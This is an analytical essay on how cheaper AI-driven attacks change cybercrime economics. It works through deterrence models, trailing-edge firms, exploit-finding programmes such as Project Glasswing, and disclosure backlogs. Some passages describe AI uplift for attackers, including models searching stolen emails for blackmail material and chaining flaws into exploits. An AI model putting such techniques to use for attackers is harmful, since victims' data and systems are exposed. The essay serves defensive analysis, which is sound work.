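AI could also help attackers tell good targets from bad. If viable firms scored 2.5 points higher instead of two, attackers would reach 19% of them even if an attack still cost $500. Cheaper attacks may also raise d, because firms that would have yielded less than the cost of an attack become viable.

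Defenders can also lower d, the share of viable firms, and a tenfold fall in d cancels a tenfold fall in T. If better basic protections cut the number of viable firms from 1,000 to 100 while attacks became ten times cheaper, T/d would return to 500 and attackers would profitably reach only about four firms. Each firm that closes an open port makes the remaining weak firms harder to pick out, so it protects firms that have done nothing.

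"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" (Herley, 2012) makes a similar argument. Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes hours. An absurd story about West African millions puts off people who would have backed out later, leaving the scammer with the most gullible. If a model can handle the correspondence, it may become worthwhile to tell a plausible story and answer everyone who replies.

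Lower costs also help attackers with little money. Herley considers someone with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attack and succeeds one time in 1,000. This person has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At $2 an attack, the chance would be below 1%, so a beginner could risk a method that only a well-funded gang could risk before.

### Organisations that scarce labour protected

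Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to companies. They call an organisation trailing-edge if it has old software, few security staff and slow patching. They argue that such organisations have often avoided attack despite spending little on security, because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. Until recently, people had to choose the target, find their way through its network and work out what was worth stealing. People with these skills could often earn a good living legally, and the police caught some of those who chose crime.

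Where most attacks already succeed, extra attackers add far more break-ins than better tools do. Extra attackers matter much less to well-defended firms. If only one attack in 100 succeeds, going from 100 attacks a year to 1,000 adds nine break-ins.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring more attacks in three ways: attackers can delegate the work to AI, more people can become attackers, and investigators will find it harder to tell who was responsible. The evidence is much better for the first than for the other two.

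Delegation matters most when many targets become available at once, such as when a batch of stolen passwords goes on sale or someone finds a flaw in a popular product. A human team can follow up only a few of these openings, while AI agents could work on many in parallel. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the same change in terms of profit. Attackers used to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target and using one crude method on millions of people, but language models may let them do detailed work on many targets.

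Cheap attacks could take away the protection that comes from using unusual software. In an example Herley calculated, splitting the same number of viable targets among 20 separate weaknesses, each needing its own attack, cut the share of viable targets worth attacking from 34% to 2%. But that advantage shrinks if AI makes it cheap to develop an attack for each weakness. Carlini's team had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19. They judged such searches too expensive to pay off in early 2025, but expected prices to keep falling. In another of their tests, a newer model found passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of its launch price.

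The claim that AI will create more attackers has less support. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to start in cybercrime. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI, and most of those helped by coding assistants were already skilled. But the researchers studied the low-level underground, not organised gangs or states. The posts they quote also date from 2025 or earlier, so the findings may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

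More attackers also don't always mean more victims. Florêncio and Herley point out that everyone who tries the same ten common passwords gets into the same accounts and has to share what is in them. Newcomers add victims mainly when they use different methods or look in different places.

The idea that AI will make attackers harder to identify is the most speculative of the three. Investigators recognise attackers by reused code, working hours and habits, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to hide many of these clues. But Hughes and colleagues found that forum users mostly adopt mainstream AI products. The companies behind these products can watch for misuse and keep records, as Anthropic did with the 793 users it acted against, though an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no such record.

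*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also says that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the volume of attacks, and that AI is removing it. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) makes a similar prediction for the Mittelstand, Germany's small and mid-sized companies, many of which seemed too small to justify a tailored attack. Neither work measures how far a lack of skilled labour limited attacks.

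Attackers may have left weak firms alone for either of two reasons, and the effect of AI depends on which. They may have known of profitable targets but lacked the people to attack them, in which case any tool that saves time will lead to more attacks. Or the attacks may have been unprofitable, in which case a tool that speeds up break-ins helps only if breaking in was a large part of the cost of an attack.

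### Turning access into money

Turning access into money may cost attackers more than breaking in does, and Herley argues that it is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so password thieves rely on money mules, people who receive a reversible payment and send the money on by a method that nobody can reverse. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits the business more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain why stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of what is in the accounts. Using AI to steal more passwords does not relieve the shortage of mules.

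For the ten million firms, the $500 cost of an attack has to include work after the break-in, such as sorting through files and negotiating with firms that never pay. Suppose that this work makes up half the cost and still needs people, while AI makes the other half ten times cheaper. An attack then costs $275, and the share of viable firms attacked rises from 4% to only 7%, instead of 31%. A fixed limit on how many victims a gang can handle would reduce the number of attacks further, because a gang with staff for 36 negotiations would gain little from having 307 victims.

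Hughes and colleagues found signs of such a bottleneck. They saw no market on the forums for AI services that automate cashing out, setting up servers or managing networks of hijacked computers. They would have expected sellers, or at least shared guides, to have appeared by then, given how these communities usually behave. But they acknowledge that established groups may be using such tools without advertising it.

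Collecting the money, though, is probably less of a bottleneck when attackers target organisations than when they target the consumers Herley had in mind. A ransomware victim sends the payment itself, so the gang doesn't need to get money out of a bank account undetected. Carlini and colleagues attribute ransomware's popularity partly to the ready-made extortion tools criminals can buy, which keep the cost of collecting fairly low.

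AI may also make extortion more profitable by searching stolen data for blackmail material. No gang could afford to have people read everything it steals. Carlini's team tested this on half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. They gave a model the emails of each of 150 employees in turn and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague. The search cost several thousand dollars with the models of the time, and the experiment can't show whether a victim would have paid. But it suggests that AI can do some of the work after the break-in, the stage that limits attackers according to the objection.

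Attacks can do enormous damage even when they earn the attackers little. The WannaCry program of 2017 spread by itself between unpatched computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion, while victims paid only about $250,000. American prosecutors blamed North Korea, whose motive remains unclear, so WannaCry may not have been meant to make money. But newcomers who do want money can learn which attacks pay only by trying them, and their failed attempts may hurt many firms before they give up.

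### Whether restraint or learning will limit the damage

Attacks may also be scarce because attackers hold back for fear of provoking a powerful state. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to keep up as attackers multiply, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. In 2021, ransomware at the fuel company Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, which the alleged attackers said they had not intended.

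This reply works for large disasters. For small firms, a simpler reply is that fear of retaliation can't explain much of their safety, because no government would retaliate over an attack on a 20-person accountancy practice. That fear may continue to protect pipelines and hospitals to some extent, but it isn't why attackers have left most trailing-edge organisations alone.

The more serious objection is that organisations tend to spend much more on security after an attack, and others may improve their security too, as most Snowflake customers apparently did after the thefts there. If defenders react fast enough, cheaper attacks would cause a short burst of losses and then leave the population better protected, with a lower d.

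Murphy and Stone doubt that firms will react quickly. Security staff are already scarce, and if many firms are attacked at once, they will all try to hire the same people. Old systems can take years to replace. Part of the harm falls on customers and the public, so a firm has less reason to act even after an attack.

The main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that lost records on about 148 million people in 2017. Years earlier, an audit had found eight shortcomings in how the company handled patches, and had recommended automated patching tools and a complete inventory of its systems. A direct competitor, Experian, had suffered a breach of similar size. Yet when a critical patch came out in March 2017, Equifax missed one old application. Intruders got in through it in May, and the company took 76 days to notice.

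The Equifax case is evidence of how slowly a company can learn, but not of how profit-seeking attackers choose their targets, because the intruders worked for the Chinese state. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that one case can't establish a general trend. But Equifax was a large firm with a security chief and regular audits, and it had been working on a plan to modernise for two years. In the example of the ten million firms, after a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, the number of profitable victims stays above its old level until about seven in ten of the viable firms have fixed their weaknesses. Most of those firms would have far fewer people than Equifax to do that work.

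## The case that cheaper attacks defeat defences that used to deter

Some organisations are rich enough to be worth attacking but avoid attack because they have closed the easy routes, and the remaining ones would cost attackers more than they would gain. An attacker with enough time and money could still get in. If AI makes the remaining routes cheaper, these organisations can lose their protection even if they have neglected nothing.

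Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* reports a warning from Anthropic researchers about Claude Mythos, a model that the company at first kept from general release because of its skill at attacking software. Many protections only make an attack slow and painstaking, and those fail against a model that can keep working through the tedious steps. Barriers that block an attack outright still hold. Most organisations rely on a mixture of the two, since none has the resources to block everything.

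### Closing one route after another

Böhme and Moore (2010) model such a defender in what they call the iterated weakest link, which they first published in 2009. The defender faces a set of threats, each a route into the system with its own cost to the attacker and a defence that closes it. In every round, the attacker takes the cheapest open route, but only if the attack is profitable. If the defender then closes that route, the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

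For example, when British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But fraudsters began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and fraud on payments made without the card present rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began giving customers devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

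In the model's main example, a music store has an asset worth $1 million, which earns $50,000 a round. A successful attack transfers $25,000 from the store to the attacker. The attacker has 25 possible routes. The cheapest costs $15,000 to use, and each one after that costs $1,000 more. Each defence costs the store $1,000 a round, and every pair of defences in place adds $100, because security measures interfere with each other.

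The number of defences needed to stop every attack is

k* = ⌊(za − x₁ + Δx) / Δx⌋

where a is the value of the asset, z the share of it lost in an attack, x₁ the cost of the cheapest route and Δx the step from one route to the next. The brackets mean rounding down. In thousands of dollars, this gives (25 − 15 + 1)/1 = 11. Eleven defences form 55 pairs, so they cost 11 + 5.5 = 16.5, or $16,500 a round. The cheapest open route now costs $26,000, which is more than the $25,000 an attack brings in, and the attacker stays away.

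The deterrence threshold, the attack cost below which attacking the store is profitable, is therefore $25,000. In the model, an attack that just breaks even also counts as worthwhile. The store gains nothing unless it closes every route up to the threshold. Closing ten routes instead of eleven would cost $14,500 and prevent no attacks, because the attacker would use the eleventh.

### Adding cheaper attacks

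Böhme and Moore were not writing about AI. The following calculation is new, and adds attack uplift to their example by multiplying the cost of every route by a number s. At s = 0.9, all attacks are 10% cheaper. The number of defences needed becomes

k* = ⌊25/s − 14⌋

up to a maximum of 25, when every route is closed.

| Fall in attack costs | Defences needed | Cost per round | Best choice for the store | Breaches |
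|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | $16,500 | Defend | None |
| 4% | 12 | $18,600 | Defend | None |
| 8% | 13 | $20,800 | Defend | None |
| 11% | 14 | $23,100 | Defend | None |
| 14% | 15 | $25,500 | Stop defending | Every round |
| 50% | 25 | $55,000 | Stop defending | Every round |

A fall of only 4% in the cost of attacks brings a twelfth route within the attacker's reach. This sensitivity is to be expected, because a defender who buys just enough protection always ends up close to the threshold. Any extra protection would cost money without preventing attacks at today's prices.

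At first, the store responds by spending more, and its security budget rises by 40%. Then the fifteenth defence brings the total to $25,500, more than the $25,000 that a breach costs. Closing some of the routes would still achieve nothing, so the store stops defending altogether and suffers a breach every round. From then on, further uplift makes no difference to it. The store loses $25,000 a round whether the attack costs the intruder $12,900 or $1,000. (The attacker's profit does keep growing, which may draw in others.)

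The switch makes little difference to the store's profits. With 14 defences, it keeps $26,900 of its $50,000 a round, and once it gives up, it keeps $25,000. But its customers go from never having their data stolen to having it stolen every round. Böhme and Moore note that the model omits costs to the public, which may justify government action even where spending little is in a firm's own interest.

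To make up for this, AI would have to cut the store's defence costs by more than it cut attack costs. If attack costs halve, more routes open up to attackers, and the store needs all 25 defences to block them. Defending would remain worthwhile only if the price of those defences fell by about 55%, from $55,000 to $25,000. Tools that halved both sides' costs would therefore leave the store undefended.

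Lowering the attacker's gain works better. For example, a tested backup lets the store refuse to pay a ransom. The number of defences the store needs depends on the ratio of the attacker's gain to the cost of attack, so if attacks become half as expensive and half as profitable, it still needs only 11.

### Why the switch is so sudden

Böhme and Moore chose their figures for illustration, so 14% is not an estimate for any real firm. The sudden switch also depends on assumptions that real attackers and defenders may not meet.

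One assumption is that an undefended store suffers a single loss per round. If it suffered two, giving up would cost $50,000 a round, and the store would keep defending until attack costs fell by 34%. With three losses a round, even 25 defences at $55,000 would be worth buying, and the store would never give up. More attackers can therefore strengthen the case for defending, if the defender can still keep them all out.

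The calculation also applies the same percentage cut to the cost of every attack. AI that helps only with routes the store has already closed changes nothing. If AI makes a single expensive route cheap, the store can close it for another $2,100 a round. The store loses in the calculation because four more routes simultaneously become cheap enough to attack.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the early version of Claude Mythos as a step change in writing exploits. The Anthropic team was most concerned that it could turn flaws into usable building blocks and join these into complete attacks. That work is difficult and expensive, which suggests that AI may help attackers most on the routes that defenders have left open because attacking them was expensive.

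*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. Language models make it cheaper to read unfamiliar code, think of possible flaws and write test cases. But a finished exploit chain, which combines several flaws into reliable access to a real target, also has to work in a real operation. Brokers have paid millions of dollars for the best chains, and the price need not fall to the cost of running a model.

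Even partial help could be enough in the music store's case, though. If AI can affect only a fifth of an attack's cost, it would have to cut that fifth by about 70% to reduce the total by 14%. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models both sides' investment in AI and assumes that AI attack tools have already become dramatically cheaper.

The store is also vulnerable because the routes into it cost attackers such similar amounts. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) extends the model to software that is still being written. Reviewing and testing the code before release removes many of the flaws that are cheapest to exploit, so the cost of attack rises more steeply from one route to the next. In the paper's version of the example, eight design reviews and 24 tests reduce the number of defences needed from 11 to three.

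By their formula, this much reviewing and testing raises the step between routes from $1,000 to about $3,600. If uplift is added to that version, which Heitzenrater and colleagues did not do, the store keeps defending until attack costs have fallen by 62%, instead of 14%. When attack costs halve, it needs ten defences at $14,500 a round. These figures leave out the price of the reviews and tests, and assume that the developers correctly fix every flaw they find. The formula was chosen for its general shape and has not been fitted to data. Still, the results suggest that a defender can gain more from making attacks steeply more expensive than from closing routes one by one.

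### Waiting for the attacker to show the way

So far, the store has known exactly what each attack costs. In practice, defenders know the cost of their own defences much better than the attacker's costs. Böhme and Moore model this uncertainty by letting each attack's true cost vary around the defender's estimate, with a larger standard deviation when the defender is less certain. In their model, the attacker knows the true costs.

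They compare a store that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each attack. The table gives their results over 25 rounds, with uncertainty in thousands of dollars.

| Uncertainty | Defences, single choice | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
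| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

The store that chooses its defences once buys an extra one as a precaution when it is slightly uncertain about attack costs, but gives up when it is very uncertain. At a standard deviation of $4,000, even a route that the store expects to cost an attacker $30,000 has about an 11% chance of costing less than $25,000, and there are too many such routes to close them all.

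The store that can add defences later starts with fewer and learns from attacks which routes are cheap. At an uncertainty of 1, it suffers more attacks than the store that chooses once, but its return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for the other store. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible budgeting, and that a firm with known holes in its defences is not necessarily incompetent.

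A rough calculation shows why waiting can save money. Suppose one more defence costs $2,000 a round, about what the eleventh adds, or $50,000 over 25 rounds. If the store waits and the route is cheap to attack, it loses $25,000 in the first round and then pays $48,000 for the defence over the other 24, a total of $73,000. If the store waits and the route is too expensive to attack, it spends nothing. The store should buy the defence in advance only if the chance that the route is worth attacking exceeds 50/73, or about 68%.

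When breaches cost more, buying in advance becomes worthwhile at a lower chance. If a breach costs the store $100,000 and the attacker's gain stays the same, buying in advance is worthwhile once the chance reaches about 34%. At $250,000, the threshold is 17%. A faster attacker has the same effect as a more expensive breach, because four losses of $25,000 before the store can close the route also add up to $100,000.

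Heitzenrater and colleagues list the conditions under which it is rational for a defender to underspend at first. The defender must be uncertain about the attacker's costs and able to react, a successful attack must not be catastrophic, and changing the defences must be fairly cheap. A shop that refunds a fraudulent payment can meet these conditions, but a company like Equifax can't, because nobody can take back stolen personal records.

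The cost of changing defences can either raise or lower investment in them. Böhme and Moore found that when each change carries a large one-off cost, a moderately uncertain defender buys more protection at the start to avoid upgrading later. But Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, note that when these costs are very high, a defender may do best to leave its defences unchanged and accept the attacks. A manufacturer whose old machines can't run current software is in a similar position.

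AI probably makes defenders more uncertain too. After a sudden improvement in what models can do, last year's ranking of attacks by cost may no longer be right. In the table, increasing uncertainty from 1 to 4 raises the share of rounds with an attack from 6.1% to 15.7%, even for a defender who can react and even though average attack costs do not fall.

Uncertainty can also make the store give up sooner. When the calculation with cheaper attacks is repeated with an uncertainty of 1, a store that chooses its defences only once gives up after attack costs fall by about 9%, rather than 14%. The effect is weaker if the store can react, because it can start with a few defences instead of paying to protect every route that might be cheap to attack.

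### Two sides with different stakes

The music store gives up because it has too little to lose compared with the price of shutting the attacker out. Varian ends his paper on reliability with a sketch of a similar contest. The chance that the system holds is P(x − y), where x is the defender's effort and y the attacker's. As before, c is the defender's cost per unit of effort and v the value of the system to the defender. The attacker pays d for each unit and gains w if the system fails. Their payoffs are

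defender: v · P(x − y) − c · x

attacker: w · [1 − P(x − y)] − d · y

Varian concludes that the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If the defender's ratio (c/v) is smaller than the attacker's (d/w), the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the defender's ratio is larger, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

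The mathematics behind this conclusion has a flaw. Varian assumes throughout his paper that each additional unit of net effort helps the defender less than the one before. Because the attacker's effort reduces net effort, each additional unit of it does more damage than the last. Varian treats the point where one more unit gains the attacker exactly what it costs as the attacker's best choice, but it is the worst.

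For example, let P be 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is net effort, and let P be zero once the attacker's effort matches the defender's. Suppose the defender's effort is 5, a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. Varian's condition puts the attacker's effort at 2.7, at which the attacker loses 1.7. Making no effort yields almost nothing, while matching the defender's effort of 5 yields a profit of 5. The attacker should therefore either make no effort or match the defender's, and Varian's equilibrium, in which the defender does just enough against an idle attacker, no longer holds.

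Varian's sketch can therefore serve only as intuition, but the intuition holds if the defender commits to a level of effort first, like someone who builds a wall before the enemy arrives. To deter a full-scale attack, the defender needs enough effort to make matching it unprofitable, which here means about w/d, or 10 units. That effort is worthwhile exactly when c/v is no greater than d/w, the same comparison that Varian made.

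In the earlier example, the bank values the system at 100 and the supplier values it at 10, and each pays 1 per unit of effort. Against this attacker, the supplier is exactly at its deterrence threshold, so any fall in attack costs makes it give up. The bank can keep deterring the attacker until attacks are ten times cheaper, although by then it needs ten times as much effort. Under the weakest-link rule, that effort doesn't protect the bank if the attacker can reach it through the supplier.

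### Whether deterrence fails suddenly or slowly

The switch in the music store example, where each defence either closes a route or doesn't, can also appear when effort is continuous. Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) calls the defender's effort above which a rational attacker no longer attacks the "price of deterrence". In one of their examples, a breach transfers 10 from the defender to the attacker, each unit of effort costs either side 1, and an unprotected system fails 75% of the time for each unit of effort by the attacker. Deterrence then takes about 6.9 units of effort by the defender.

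Cheaper attacks have much the same effect in this example as they did for the music store. This extension is new, and assumes that a defender's effort of z divides the system's vulnerability by 1 + z. As attack costs fall by up to 25%, the defender does best to raise effort to about 9.4, and no attack takes place. After a 30% fall, the best effort is only 0.25, and the chance of a breach is 92%.

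Defences can also weaken more gradually. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* describes a race to find flaws in which a somewhat faster defender wins somewhat more often, so partial protection has some value. The model has three outcomes: the defender buys no extra protection, buys enough to deter the attacker, or buys some and tolerates some attacks.

One of its experiments varies the attacker's cost per unit of search. At a cost of 4 or more, the existing defences are enough to deter attacks. Between 4 and 0.6, the defender does best by buying whatever extra defence is needed to deter them. Below 0.6, attacks begin, but the defender keeps defending. For costs between about 0.25 and 0.6, the model's formulas imply that the chance of a breach is 1 − c/0.6, where c is the attacker's cost. A 14% fall in cost from the 0.6 threshold therefore raises the chance of a breach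 from zero to 14%, whereas a fall of the same size in the music store raises it from zero to certainty.

Both this experiment and the music store example use invented parameters, so neither can show how quickly real deterrence fails. Deterrence collapses suddenly when an intruder can bypass a partial defence, as in the music store, but declines gradually when a partial defence still improves the defender's chance of finding a flaw first, as in this experiment.

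When attacks are very cheap, paying for faster repair becomes better than paying to find flaws sooner. At an attacker's cost of 0.125, the defender does best to put all its extra spending into shortening breaches and none into finding flaws. A defender who does this spends 62% less time compromised than one who can only pay to find flaws sooner, and its total cost, including losses from breaches, is 38% lower. The music store can't reduce its losses this way, because each breach costs it the same however quickly it responds.

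## The case that shared defence decides the outcome

The music store and the bank each bought their own defences, but many of the routes into their systems run through software they share with thousands of others. If the maker of a shared program fixes a flaw, a route closes for everyone who installs the update. Closing one route cost the music store at least $1,000 a round. A thousand such stores would pay at least $1 million a round to close it separately, while the maker fixes the flaw only once.

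On this view, AI may help the few teams that maintain important software more than it helps attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme based on this idea. It gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos to repair their own code. Anthropic also used the model to search other people's software. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website and put up a convincing copy of the site. Few owners of those devices could have found the flaw themselves.

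Finding a given flaw follows the best-shot rule, because one capable team is enough. Finding all the flaws in a program is closer to the total-effort rule, because teams with different methods find different flaws. In both cases, a careless organisation elsewhere doesn't make the search less successful.

### When both sides search harder

Attackers can search the same software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a zero-day is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's enough to find D, then

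expected zero-days = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

This multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share the defender has missed. The table uses their example of a program with ten flaws and assumes equal effort. The last column, which is an addition to their model, assumes that each side finds exactly the number shown.

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
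|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to follow the same pattern, favouring attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is already measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited.

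The last column is less encouraging for defenders. When each side finds nine flaws instead of five, the expected number of zero-days falls by almost two-thirds, but the chance that the attacker has at least one falls only from 99.6% to 90%. An attacker who needs only one zero-day is hardly worse off until the defender has found nearly every flaw. Other layers of defence may still stop that attacker, but searching for flaws is not enough on its own.

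The formula also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI models, they may find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour the defender. But they also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find. In that case, defenders' searches would barely reduce the number of flaws left for attackers to find.

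In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but a real flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. If the defender finds eight of the ten flaws but fixes only one, an attacker who finds eight has 7.2 usable flaws on average, rather than the model's 1.6.

### Software that keeps changing

The long-run advantage for defenders depends on a program having a fixed number of flaws. Murphy and Stone object that real systems rarely stay the same. Vendors change their code and add features, and even a security fix can introduce a new flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

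Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and gains 100 more each year. A team that fixes 90 a year never catches up, one that fixes 150 needs 20 years to clear them all, and one that fixes 400 needs just over three. If one fix in four introduces a new flaw, the team that fixes 150 a year needs 80 years and the team that fixes 400 needs five.

AI can speed up both writing new code and fixing old code. If it doubled the first team's fixes to 300 a year but also tripled the number of new flaws to 300 a year, the number of unfixed flaws would stay the same.

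### Pooling what defenders see

Defenders can also share information about attacks. A strange login may mean little to one security team but match something another team saw the day before. Bono uses a contest model to work out how much such information is worth when attackers and defenders both invest in AI.

For a single route, which Bono calls an attack surface, the chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

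Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment, and s is the breadth of the information, or signal, that the defender can use. The attacker's AI raises h, the strength of attacks, and lowers δ, the effectiveness of the defender's AI. Stronger attacks hurt every defender, but the fall in δ hurts only those who have invested in AI, since the others have no AI defences to weaken.

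For example, if q₀ is 20% and δ, s and h all equal 1, three units of defensive AI reduce the chance of a breach to 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles h, the chance rises to 11%, and if it also halves δ, the chance rises to 17%. Without defensive AI, the attacker's AI would raise the chance from 20% to 33%.

These figures are for a fixed level of investment by the defender. When Bono lets the defender choose the best level, the chance of a breach is proportional to the square root of h/δ, as long as investing remains worthwhile. Doubling h and halving δ quadruples that ratio, so the chance of a breach doubles even after the defender adjusts its investment.

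Bono's arms race ratio, R, compares how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of the defender's lowers it:

R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

Here h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests more. The first term comes from stronger attacks and the second from weakened defences. When R is below 1, the defender's next unit has a larger effect than the attacker's. Both terms grow with d, so a defender who starts with the advantage can lose it by investing more. But R compares the effects of units of deployed AI rather than dollars, and we can't use it to predict who will win.

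Most organisations have many routes to watch and a limited number of people to watch them. In Bono's benchmark case, a defender with N routes has only s/N of the signal for each. Pooling, measured by γ, lets what the defender learns on one route help on the others. It runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete pooling. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

R₀ = αN / (δ₀s · [1 + γ(N − 1)])

where α and δ₀ are the starting values of h′ and δ. The table shows R₀ for a defender who would have a ratio of 0.5 with a single route.

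| Pooling (γ) | 1 route | 10 routes | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With complete pooling, N cancels out, so extra routes no longer shift the ratio in the attacker's favour. Partial pooling also limits their effect, because R₀ never exceeds its single-route value divided by γ, however many routes there are. This is why R₀ stays below 1 when γ is 0.5.

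Even with pooling, a defender with 100 routes is less safe than one with a single route, because the attacker has 100 chances. In the example where three units of defensive AI cut the chance of a breach to 6%, the chance that at least one of ten such routes fails is 45% with complete pooling and 83% without it.

### What Bono proves and what Bono argues

Bono proves the result about pooling for a single organisation that combines information from its own systems, using a model that leaves out the cost of pooling. From this result, Bono argues that organisations as a group spend too much on private defence and too little on sharing information with each other, but acknowledges that neither claim comes from a formal model with many defenders.

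The claim about sharing describes a familiar case of free riding, since an organisation that contributes information gets only part of the benefit. The claim about private defence is weaker. Bono reasons that when one firm protects itself, attackers move on to another, so part of the spending only shifts the harm. That can be true of an attacker choosing among a few rich firms, but in a mass attack each firm's patching helps the others. The British survey also shows little sign of too much private defence, since most businesses in it lacked some basic protections.

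Bono also argues that enough pooling deters complicated attacks that span several routes. This follows almost directly from the assumptions that such attacks are profitable without pooling, become steadily less profitable as pooling increases, and eventually lose money. An attacker with a great deal to gain, such as a foreign intelligence service, would probably switch to a simpler attack instead of giving up.

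Pooling is also less useful when attackers break into a software supplier and hide malicious code in its product. Bono points out that pooling can't stop the code from reaching the supplier's customers, though it may help them notice what the attackers do next.

### What AI found, and how much was fixed

By early 2026, several companies were using AI to find flaws on a large scale. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* lists OpenAI's Aardvark, launched in late 2025, and internal agents at Amazon and Microsoft. It also reports that Anthropic had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse.

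Project Glasswing began in April 2026, and by late May Anthropic and its partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Progress has been slower in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table combines May and November figures from Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes some of the May figures, and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

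| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%. But over that period they received more than six new reports for every fix they released, and the number of unfixed reported flaws tripled to about 4,500.

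VulnCheck, which sells information on vulnerabilities, calls the results a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone who could fix them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

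VulnCheck's argument about quality is stronger. Outside security firms judged 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real flaws, but that includes flaws already reported and flaws maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as minor.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would produce the same figure.

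The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. This suggests more overlap between different searches than Rescorla expected, although the count doesn't show who else found the flaws. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, overlap should help defenders, but only if they fix what they find. Overlap also means an attacker with a similar model may be able to find many of the 4,500 flaws that maintainers know about but haven't fixed.

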